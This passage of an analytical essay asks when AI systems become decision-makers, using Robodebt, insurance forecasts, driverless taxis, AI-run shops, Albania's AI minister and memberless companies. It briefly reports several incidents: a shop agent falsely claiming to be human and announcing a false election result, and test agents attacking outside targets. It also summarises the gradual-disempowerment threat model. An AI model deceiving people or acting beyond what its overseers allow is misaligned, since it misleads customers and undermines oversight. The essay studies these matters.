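Comparing revenue with revenue avoids this error but still exaggerates what companies can do. Amazon has to spend most of its revenue on goods, warehouses and wages to stay in business. A government has commitments too, but it can raise taxes, change the law and send people to prison. Large companies are powerful mainly within their own business, where they may decide more than many governments do.

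### A formula that sent out debts

AI systems own nothing and have no legal standing, so they come to make high-stakes decisions mostly because people delegate decisions to them, use them at scale and depend on them. To see whether a system is deciding anything, we can ask who set the goal, who chose the action and who could overrule that choice.

From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. Robodebt spread the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. If she couldn't disprove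 this, perhaps with old payslips, the government sent her a debt notice.

Robodebt could start about 20,000 of these checks a week, roughly as many as the department had previously started in a year. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

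Ministers and senior officials set the goal of saving money. They also effectively chose the action taken in each case when they adopted the averaging rule, since anyone could have calculated its result. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need new legislation. Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time. Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of its members rejected the averaging. The department did not challenge those rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else.

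Robodebt, the Australian government's automated welfare debt scheme, had enormous power but no agency, because it responded in only one way to one kind of mismatch between income records and had no means of tracking whether people really owed the money.

### Predicting a patient's recovery

An algorithm used in American health insurance learned from past cases to predict when a patient would be ready to leave a nursing home. In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. The news outlet STAT reported in its 2023 investigation *Denied by AI* that the algorithm had predicted she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for about three more weeks of treatment.

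The tool came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compared a patient with records of earlier patients and estimated how long recovery would take. The estimate's effect on care depended on how staff used it. STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and in 2023 within 1%. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only to guide care, not to decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, the managers' target made the estimate almost a decision about how long a patient would stay.

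The insurer's doctors could overrule the forecast, and patients could appeal a refusal. In 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth, claiming that the tool had a 90% error rate because more than nine in ten of the refusals that were appealed were reversed. They also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which about 18 would succeed. Patients with the best cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals. But when so few patients appeal, a right of appeal can be a weak check on a system that handles thousands of cases.

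The insurer set the goal in this case and benefited from short stays. The algorithm supplied an assessment of the facts, and the staff acted on it with varying freedom to disagree. In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states in which private firms use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. Here too, people decided what to reward before the software was used. The firms receive a share of the savings, though a clinician has to confirm every refusal.

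### Cars that nobody is driving

Nobody can decide in advance what a driverless taxi should do at each moment. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The taxi braked but still hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic would have made sense after a minor one. The explanation has the same form as the one for List's tea drinker, since the taxi's action depended on what it represented as true and what it was set to achieve. Engineers had set the goal of leaving traffic after a collision, and pulling over may have been more a fixed reaction than a choice. But the same software also planned routes, gave way to cyclists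 and drove around parked vans, in combinations that no engineer had listed.

Nobody could have overruled the taxi in time. Waymo, which also runs driverless taxis, says that its remote staff can answer questions a car sends about a confusing scene, but that the car's software stays in control and doesn't have to follow their suggestions. Participants at the Oxford symposium similarly said that requiring human approval often defeats the purpose of using AI agents.

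Although the taxis controlled their own driving, people decided over the following days and months whether the service would continue. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work. Leading research, rather than just helping with it, presumably means choosing many of the steps, such as which experiment to run after a surprising result. If so, Claude's choices are much broader than those a driverless taxi makes.

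The figure needs some caution because Anthropic produced it about its own product and used its own models to rate the work. It also measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from its share of the important decisions. If people chose every project and approved every change to the next model, Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still decide very little about its direction. But supervision may become a formality if the supervisors have far more work to check than they can read.

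The stakes of experiments on language models are indirect. One experiment rarely affects anyone's health or livelihood, but thousands of them may determine what the next model can do and whether it is safe for a hospital to use. Here people set the broad goals, Claude decided much of how to pursue them, and Anthropic's staff could overrule Claude if they noticed a reason to.

### A test for a new decision-maker

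List suggests that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own may be the first artefacts in history to be genuine decision-makers. But "on their own" is ambiguous. Robodebt raised debts without anyone checking them, so in one sense it acted on its own, yet it only applied what officials had already decided. The cases suggest a test with three parts. A system is a new decision-maker, and not just an instrument of an old one, if:

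- the matter was still open when it reached the system, because nobody had already chosen the act or fixed it with a rule;
- the system settled the matter through its own representations and goals;
- its choice took effect without anybody else deciding the matter afresh.

To check whether a matter was open, we can imagine replacing the system with another that does the same job, with the same owner, policy and facts, and ask whether the outcome could differ. Any correct program for averaging incomes would have sent out the same debts, but a different taxi might have stayed where it was. This test isn't enough on its own, because replacing one coin with another could change how it lands, and coins don't decide anything. The system's own representations and goals must also explain the choice.

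The test doesn't require the system to set its own final goal, just as it didn't require the locksmith to choose which door to open. A system can also pass if people have the power to overrule it later, since a trial judge decides a case even though a higher court may reverse her. She decides much less if another judge rehears every case from the beginning, but the decision is still hers if the second judge approves her rulings without reading them. How much the system decides therefore depends on how often people actually reconsider its choices, regardless of their formal authority to do so.

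| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the act | Who could overrule it | New decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and officials | Officials, by adopting the rule | Ministers; a tribunal, one case at a time | No |
| Recovery predictions | The insurer | Staff, under pressure to follow the forecast | The insurer's doctors; appeals, which few patients made | Mostly no |
| Driverless taxi | The company and its engineers | The taxi's software | Nobody in time; company and regulators afterwards | Yes, for how it drives |
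| Claude in research | Anthropic | Claude, for many of the steps | Anthropic's researchers | Partly, depending on how closely they check |

A system can therefore be a new decision-maker in one matter and an instrument in another. The recovery predictions are the hardest case to classify. If staff nearly always followed the forecast, the length of a patient's stay was undecided until the algorithm produced a number, and no person really reconsidered it. The algorithm still fails the second part of the test, because it estimated how long patients would need and had no goal that ending their care would serve. The insurer supplied the goal, so the decision was mostly the insurer's, made with a forecast that its staff had stopped questioning. Counting accurate prediction as a goal could make the algorithm more of a decision-maker, but ending Frances Walter's care did not make the prediction more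 accurate.

### A new power or a new instrument?

*The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, argues that some AI systems are now centres of power themselves, whereas older technologies such as the printing press strengthened existing powers. They count a system as a centre of power if other actors have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They compare such a system to states and companies, which people came to treat as actors because it was practical. A market doesn't qualify, because it contains no bounded organisation that produces decisions we can attribute to it.

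The rival view, close to Wiener's, is that AI extends the reach of the firms and states that own it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool and argue that people can and should stay in control of it.

Robodebt meets the Digital Gorilla criterion at least as well as a driverless taxi does. Hundreds of thousands of people had to respond to it, its letters counted as debts, and most recipients could not avoid it. So the criterion identifies systems with power over people, whether or not that power is their own. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues might accept this, since they set out to describe how institutions work rather than to define agency. But it matters for their purpose of showing where power lies, because anyone who looked for it in Robodebt's software would have overlooked the ministers who could switch the system off.

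They also say that a bank is reacting to another actor when it freezes an account in response to its fraud-detection system. The customer may well experience it that way, but the bank chose how suspicious a payment has to be before it freezes an account, and it can change that setting if too many customers complain.

The two views make different predictions about mistakes. If a system is an instrument, the mistakes that last should mostly be ones its owner can tolerate, because the owner has every reason to fix the others. Robodebt fits this well, since its mistakes brought in money and the government kept it going for years after a tribunal found fault with it. The refusals of care fit too. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as it automated more of the process. Two other large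 insurers, Humana and CVS, also refused this care far more often than other kinds. This suggests a shared financial motive more than the effect of any one piece of software, though the figures aren't proof.

If a system is a power in its own right, we should sometimes see it act in ways that serve nobody who owns or runs it. The Cruise accident was a disaster for the company as well as the pedestrian, and the AI agents that attacked outside targets during AISI's tests did something neither AISI nor the developers wanted. But an ordinary fault can also harm a machine's owner, as when a lorry's brakes fail, so such cases support the new-power view only when we need the system's own goals and representations to explain what it did. This is true of AISI's agents and, to a lesser extent, of the Cruise taxi.

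The views also differ on what happens when an owner wants to get rid of a system. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to award A-level grades to pupils whose exams it had cancelled, and a public outcry led it to abandon the results within days. Amazon dropped a recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat both cases as signs that AI's legitimacy is fragile. They say an AI system gets its standing from the people who rely on it, and can't apologise or promise to reform when it fails. This is a large concession, because a power that disappears as soon as its sponsors withdraw their support is very hard to distinguish from an instrument.

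They could answer that the East India Company also began with borrowed authority, and that Britain needed more than two centuries to take it back. That is true, but by then the Company had its own army and tax revenue, and the AI systems in these cases had nothing similar. The closest equivalent is people's dependence on them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that an automated fraud check in Britain's welfare system flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and that officials paused only parts of it. But officials may have kept the rest because they wanted it, as the instrument view would predict.

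The instrument view better explains who holds large-scale power in these cases. The welfare and health insurance systems affected the most people but had the least agency. The taxi had more agency, but only over how to drive. The new-power view is right about particular acts, which can matter a great deal to the person in front of the car, but it overstates AI's role by placing it beside the state as a centre of power.

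Claude's work at Anthropic could change this assessment, because it involves wide choices whose effects may spread through every product built on the next model. The instrument view still fits if researchers check the work closely, but if they approve nearly everything because they can't keep up, Claude will be making decisions that formally belong to them. How often the researchers reject or reverse Claude's choices, and how long they spend on each, would be better evidence of who is deciding than the 26% is.

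## Organisations in which AI systems hold decision-making roles

Claude now makes some of the choices behind Anthropic's research, though the company's researchers can overrule it. A mixed group is an organisation in which both humans and AI systems hold decision-making roles. The usual arguments for group agency depend on the assumption that a group's members are people, so it isn't obvious that a group stays an agent as AI systems take over its roles.

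### Replacing a firm's roles one at a time

A hypothetical coffee company has three directors, a manager, an analyst and a few shops. Its internal decision structure includes a rule that it opens a new shop if and only if local demand is strong and it can afford the rent. The company then replaces its people with AI systems, one role at a time.

An AI adviser changes very little. It may suggest a new shop, but the suggestion has no effect unless it changes a director's mind.

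The analyst's role matters more if the company's rules make the AI analyst's forecasts the official view of demand. Suppose the analyst forecasts strong demand and all three directors privately doubt it. The directors vote only on whether the company can afford the rent, and they agree that it can, so the shop opens. When the workers' firm bought a safety device against every worker's judgment, a majority had at least accepted each premise, but no director of the coffee company accepts the premise about demand.

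When a company's rule is to accept its software's demand forecast, the company's attitudes no longer supervene on human attitudes. Two such companies could have directors who hold all the same attitudes, including acceptance of that rule, and still differ about demand because their software produced different forecasts. List and Pettit could restore supervenience by counting the software as a member, provided it has attitudes. If it is only a formula, the company's view depends partly on equipment, as a warehouse's stock records already depend on a barcode scanner.

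An AI manager hires staff, orders supplies and sets prices between board meetings. The directors still choose the company's aims and budget, but the AI makes most of the company's plans without any human considering them. When AI systems replace the board too, they choose the company's aims.

French held that a company can outlive the replacement of all its members, so replacing them with AI systems doesn't by itself end the group agent. The number of distinct points of view that the company's rules combine matters more. If one AI system fills every office, that system is the agent and the company is its instrument, as in a company whose founder decides everything.

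| Role given to AI | Does the group agent survive? | Do its attitudes still depend on people's? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Yes | Yes, as before | Any director, by ignoring the advice |
| Analyst | Yes | Partly, since the company can believe what no person believes | The board, by checking forecasts or dropping the rule |
| Manager | Usually | Yes for its aims, much less for its daily plans | The board, the bank, or staff who refuse an order |
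| Board | Only if the rules combine several systems' judgments | Only through its owners and whoever wrote its rules | Shareholders and courts |

### Shops with an AI in charge

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a version of Claude named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the agent's instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit. People set the goal, and Claudius chose products and prices. It lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

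Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI called Claudius ran a shop, this time with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but granted about eight times as many. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it added no new point of view. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped far more, because it then had that information when it made an offer.

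People still had to step in. Claudius could not pay for anything without a human. When the two agents were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the job, and the project's overseers had to give it back to Cash.

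In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent named Luna, also built on Claude, in charge of a full-sized shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired two full-time workers. In Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson says that Andon's AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, claims that no human approved Luna's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance.

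The first worker dismissed from the shop managed by the AI system Luna had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called this the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human. But Luna acted more as an adviser than as a manager, because people requested the assessment and approved the recommendation. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay.

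etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the lab stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, and the shop had taken about $20,000, roughly what the AI itself had cost. On those figures the shop had spent about $60,000 in all. Rent and the AI bill would account for nearly the whole sum, leaving almost nothing for stock or two people's wages, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the costs separately and the real loss is larger.

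A café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs opened the same month under an agent named Mona, has done no better. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within a month the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona had arranged permits, suppliers and job advertisements competently. It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, apparently because earlier orders had dropped out of the text it was working from.

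Andon Labs later moved Mona from Google's model to one of OpenAI's, while the café kept its name, staff and premises. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether after noticing unsold pastries going to waste over the summer, and that hungry customers walked out. By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

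These few experiments all come from one company, Andon Labs, which runs them to find out where the agents fail. They are decent evidence that an AI agent can fill a manager's role, in the sense of deciding hundreds of small matters that nobody else has decided, but they offer little evidence that a firm can yet do without people who notice when something has gone wrong.

### Albania's AI minister

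In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system named Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on a government website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama promised at the time that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new cabinet gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running Diella.

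Rama soon narrowed the promise. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that an official at the agency that built Diella also said it would not handle procurement alone. A government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives autumn of the following year as the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement.

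In November 2026 the Albanian press still called Diella a minister. For example, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a video message in which Diella presented a procurement reform. In the speech that launched the reform, published by the Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. Diella was being prepared to help with specifications, price limits and assessing bids, while humans would still make the decisions.

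Diella holds a high office, but no one has shown that it has authority over any contract. Luna decides what the shop sells, although it holds no legal office and nobody works for it.

An AI minister could gain real authority if officials began to accept its assessments of bids without reading them. Whoever controlled the software might then control the tenders. Rama says that technology has no friends, but the people who maintain it have friends and could favour them. This is a realistic concern in Albania, where El País reports that prosecutors placed the two top officials of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of bid-rigging.

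### Companies without human members

Luna's shop and Rama's government both have people at the top. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that American law may already allow a company that has none. His route, which he set out in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), uses the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, whom the law calls members, can write most of their own rules in an operating agreement. Bayern's steps are simple:

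1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain AI system determines.
3. The person leaves, and the company carries on without any members.

In this arrangement, the software controls the company, but only the company is a legal person. The obvious obstacle is that under the uniform act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and this one isn't on the list, so Bayern concludes that the agreement can override it. If a court disagreed, he suggests that two LLCs could each be the other's only member.

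Lynn LoPucki extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expects companies with no human controllers to do best at crime, because the state would have nobody to imprison. He also doubts that governments would stop them. States and countries compete to register companies, and a company registered in one place can do business in many others, so one lax jurisdiction could be enough to let these companies operate elsewhere. Registers also often don't show who controls a company.

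Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not accept Bayern's reading, because legislatures wrote these statutes for people who want to do business together. A court could also ask how an operating agreement, which the act defines as an agreement of the members, can bind a company that has no members. Bayern's argument is stronger on the wording of the 90-day rule, but judges seldom let a gap in a list create a new kind of legal actor that legislators did not vote to create.

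Legislatures can close the gap, and some existing rules already narrow it. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. American banks also have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it, though companies can avoid this check by using cryptocurrency. LoPucki's point about lax jurisdictions still holds, because one state's ban has little effect on companies that register elsewhere.

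An easier route, which needs no clever reading of the law, is for a human director to sign whatever the software produces. The company then satisfies every rule about human directors, but its director is the reverse of Diella, a person who holds an office while a machine exercises the authority.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors worry less about any one company than about what happens when most institutions need people less. Their argument does not assume that any AI system seeks power or deceives anyone.

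1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they cannot run without human work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI systems become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition pushes each firm and state to use them, since those that hold back fall behind.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them, and people have less to bargain with.
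5. The losses reinforce each other. For example, firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws may weaken workers further.
6. Eventually people can't correct the institutions at all, and the loss may be permanent.

A government that depends on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks, who may leak a document or work slowly. If AI systems fought, administered and produced the taxable wealth, a government could ignore a general strike. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

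The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. But Norway still needed its citizens as nurses, teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, so we can't infer from its history what would happen to a state that didn't need them.

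Laws can protect people who have no economic leverage. Pensioners, for example, have rights and incomes although few employers need them, and courts enforce their claims whether or not they are useful. But pensioners live among workers who still have leverage, expect to grow old, and vote for the same protections. If nobody had any leverage, the law would last only as long as those who controlled the police and the courts were willing to obey it.

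People might also keep their power through ownership. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, and governments could tax it or give every citizen shares. This would replace wages quite well but influence less well. Most people own little, and shareholders in a large firm seldom overrule its managers, for the same reason that one member of Coleman's fund of 1,001 people seldom changes the result. Ownership also has to be spread before people lose the power to demand it.

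Economists might put more trust in competition, since rival firms have to please customers whether or not they employ people. A supermarket run entirely by AI would still lose customers if it stopped stocking what they wanted, as Mona's café did. But competition protects people only while they have money to spend, and it also drives the third step of the argument. According to etailment, Petersson is glad that Luna treats its staff kindly, but he points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. If that holds in real markets, firms that use kinder models may not survive.

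Kulveit and his co-authors also have to explain why people would let this happen. AI systems that served their users faithfully could warn them that they were losing influence and help them to organise. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that this would probably help, but that a warning doesn't remove the pressure on a firm whose rivals have already cut their staff. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether people could coordinate in time, and neither side has much evidence on that. The failures at Andon's shop and café suggest that the second step is still some way off for small retailers, though they involved particular models in 2026 and are weak evidence about later ones.

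The argument is convincing that people would lose one important protection. It doesn't establish that votes, courts and property would all fail without it.

### Can a mixed group be blameworthy?

A company that relies less on people may also become harder to blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox starts from the view that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A human-only company can grasp moral matters through its members, just as it builds planes through them. He thinks present AI systems have no such grasp.

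He imagines a future Boeing in which AI systems hold many of the posts of engineer, manager and quality inspector. The remaining people could still give the company an understanding of right and wrong. But he argues that the company is culpable for a particular act only if it could have applied that understanding to the act, which requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the act about. Employing a thoughtful ethics officer would not make Boeing culpable for an inspection that only software could have influenced.

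Storrs-Fox objects to blaming only the individual human members of a mixed group, because each person's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the harm, as in Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated products. We also can't always blame the human members as a group of their own, because they may not be a group agent. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, aren't a group agent, since they have no goals or decisions apart from everyone else's. They wouldn't become one merely because AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees.

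That argument works well where the people are scattered through the organisation, but less well for Andon Market, because the people who oversee Luna already form a company with its own founders, aims and decisions. If Luna's rota broke the law on rest breaks, we could blame Andon Labs without first deciding whether Luna was one of its members.

Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles humans must fill. The capacity to intervene seems to be what matters, so a reviewer who approved a dismissal without reading it would not excuse the company, because she could have read it. But the capacity has to be real, and a reviewer who must approve 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each. It would be hard to argue that the company could draw on her conscience in any of them.

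His view also seems to reward a company for removing people from roles where their judgment would count. One possible reply is that the removal is itself something the company did, and that people took part in the decision. We blame drunk drivers for what they do at the wheel partly because they chose to drink. Likewise, a company that replaced its safety inspectors with software it had reason to distrust could be culpable for the replacement and for the harm it should have foreseen. This reply works better for reckless replacements than for careful ones that go wrong in a way nobody could have expected.

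Storrs-Fox believes that groups made up of both humans and AI agents will often give us someone to hold responsible for what an AI agent does, because the agent's act will also be the group's. He therefore suggests that we should often require AI agents to act only as members of such groups, with humans in the right places. On his account, a group made up entirely of today's AI systems could not be culpable for anything.

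## Groups made up of AI systems

A group of AI systems that can't be culpable might still be an agent, as a cat is. Developers now often split a large job among several AI agents, making one the project manager and others the programmers. It isn't obvious when such a team is an agent in its own right and when it is only several agents working on the same job. The arguments about the judges and the workers' firm are of limited help because they concern groups whose members vote on agreed questions, and many teams of AI agents never vote. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that apply to any group, however it makes decisions.

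### One decision-maker or several

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts from an idea close to Dennett's, that a group is a collective agent if we can correctly predict its behaviour by treating its members' joint actions as the choice of one rational agent with a goal.

To make this precise, they compare two models of the same situation. In the detailed model, each member makes its own choices. In the simple model, one decision-maker replaces the group. The simple model has to be right about what normally happens and also about what happens after an intervention, which is a change that someone makes to the situation. In outline, the group passes if:

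*detailed model after a change, in summary = simple model after the matching change*

Interventions matter because a model can predict ordinary behavior correctly even when it is wrong about the cause. For example, one model might assume that office workers leave at five because they are tired, and another that they leave because the building closes. Both predict the same departure time on an ordinary day, but if the building stays open until eight, only the first predicts that workers will still leave at five.

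The main example is actor-critic, a common design for systems that learn by trial and error. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor's goal is a high prediction from the critic, while the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, but the pair behaves as if it wants the reward.

Suppose the pair controls a delivery robot that can take the main road or a back road, and the reward is a tip. The robot arrives on time 80% of the time by the main road and 50% of the time by the back road. Customers tip 90% of the time when it is punctual and 10% of the time when it is late. An accurate critic predicts these chances of a tip:

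- main road: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- back road: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The actor takes the main road. If customers start tipping 90% of the time for late deliveries and 10% of the time for punctual ones, the critic's predictions become 0.26 for the main road and 0.50 for the back road, and the actor switches to the back road. A single agent that wanted tips would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, because the critic's best prediction is the expected reward.

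The proof explains a result that had puzzled researchers. A standard method for finding incentives in a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world, such as whether the robot arrives on time. The whole system clearly does, so an engineer who checked each part's goal separately would miss the goal of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the pair could also be drawn as a single agent, but they hadn't shown why that was legitimate.

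The proof covers changes to the roads, the tips and the robot's action, but not to the critic, which doesn't appear in the simple model. If someone rigged the critic to favour the back road, the actor would take that road, and the pair would no longer act like a single agent seeking tips. So whether a group passes the test can depend on which changes an investigator considers.

### Agents that want nothing

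The test would be worthless if it allowed every possible goal. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. If every outcome gets the same number, anything a thing does is a best choice, so even a stone counts as a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent to every outcome. This description is never wrong, but like the lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is, it can't be used to predict anything.

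Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it changes how it responds when the workings of its surroundings change. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because, if an electrician crossed the wires so that its "on" signal turned the boiler off, it would still send "on" whenever the room was cold. The robot's controllers pass because they changed roads when customers changed their habits.

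This condition doesn't rule out every trivial case. Something that changed its behaviour arbitrarily whenever its surroundings changed would still count as rational if it had no preferences, because it couldn't choose badly. A convincing case also needs a goal specific enough that some behaviour would count against it.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make two agents into one. Suppose two AI agents with the same goal have to exchange files and can each use an old format or a new one. Their work earns one point if both use the old format, two if both use the new one, and none if they differ. When both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it indefinitely. A single agent in charge of both would choose the new format, so modeling the pair as one agent would wrongly predict that they switch.

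The result changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new format, and the pair passes the test. So whether two systems together form a further agent can depend on how they reason about each other, even if their goals stay the same.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, to find out how much agency different voting rules produce. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and are harmed by the world's total. The researchers changed how much citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how each country would then vote. They then checked how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicted the results. The baseline in the table always predicts the pollution levels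 from before the change.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their gains and losses, with payments that reward honesty, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
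| Random dictator | A lottery picks one citizen, who decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result is mostly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' preferences gives a country preferences of the same mathematical form, so a model that treats the country as one agent is exactly right, and the remaining error comes from estimating the model. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

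The random dictator's failure is harder to interpret. No model could predict from citizens' preferences alone whom the lottery will pick, so some of the error is due to chance. After the lottery, the country acts as consistently as a person does, because one person makes its decisions.

A country with the same dictator for life would easily pass the test, and so would the company whose founder decides everything. Passing is therefore evidence that a group behaves like one agent, but not that this agent is distinct from one of its members. The actor-critic pair is a better example of a distinct agent, because neither part has the pair's goal. A realist like List would also want to know whether the group has the right internal states. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside, and they don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. They discuss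 groups of language models but didn't run the test on any.

### Measuring coordination

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl experimented on language models to look for what information theorists call synergy, which is information that several agents carry together but none carries alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a bell rings if the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict whether the bell will ring, but you can be certain once you see both. Riedl measured how much the agents' joint behaviour helped predict what the group would do next, beyond what any single agent's behaviour could predict.

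His groups played a guessing game in which each agent names a number and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 100 and ten identical agents each guess 12, they are 20 over. If all of them then drop to 8, they are 20 under, and they may swing back and forth for a long time. They do better if some repeat their guess while others change theirs, but they have to take on these roles without discussing them.

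Riedl varied the instructions. Groups that received only the rules showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between the agents. When he gave each agent a persona, they developed stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, those differences complemented each other and served the shared goal. Comparison groups with no coordination did not show the same pattern.

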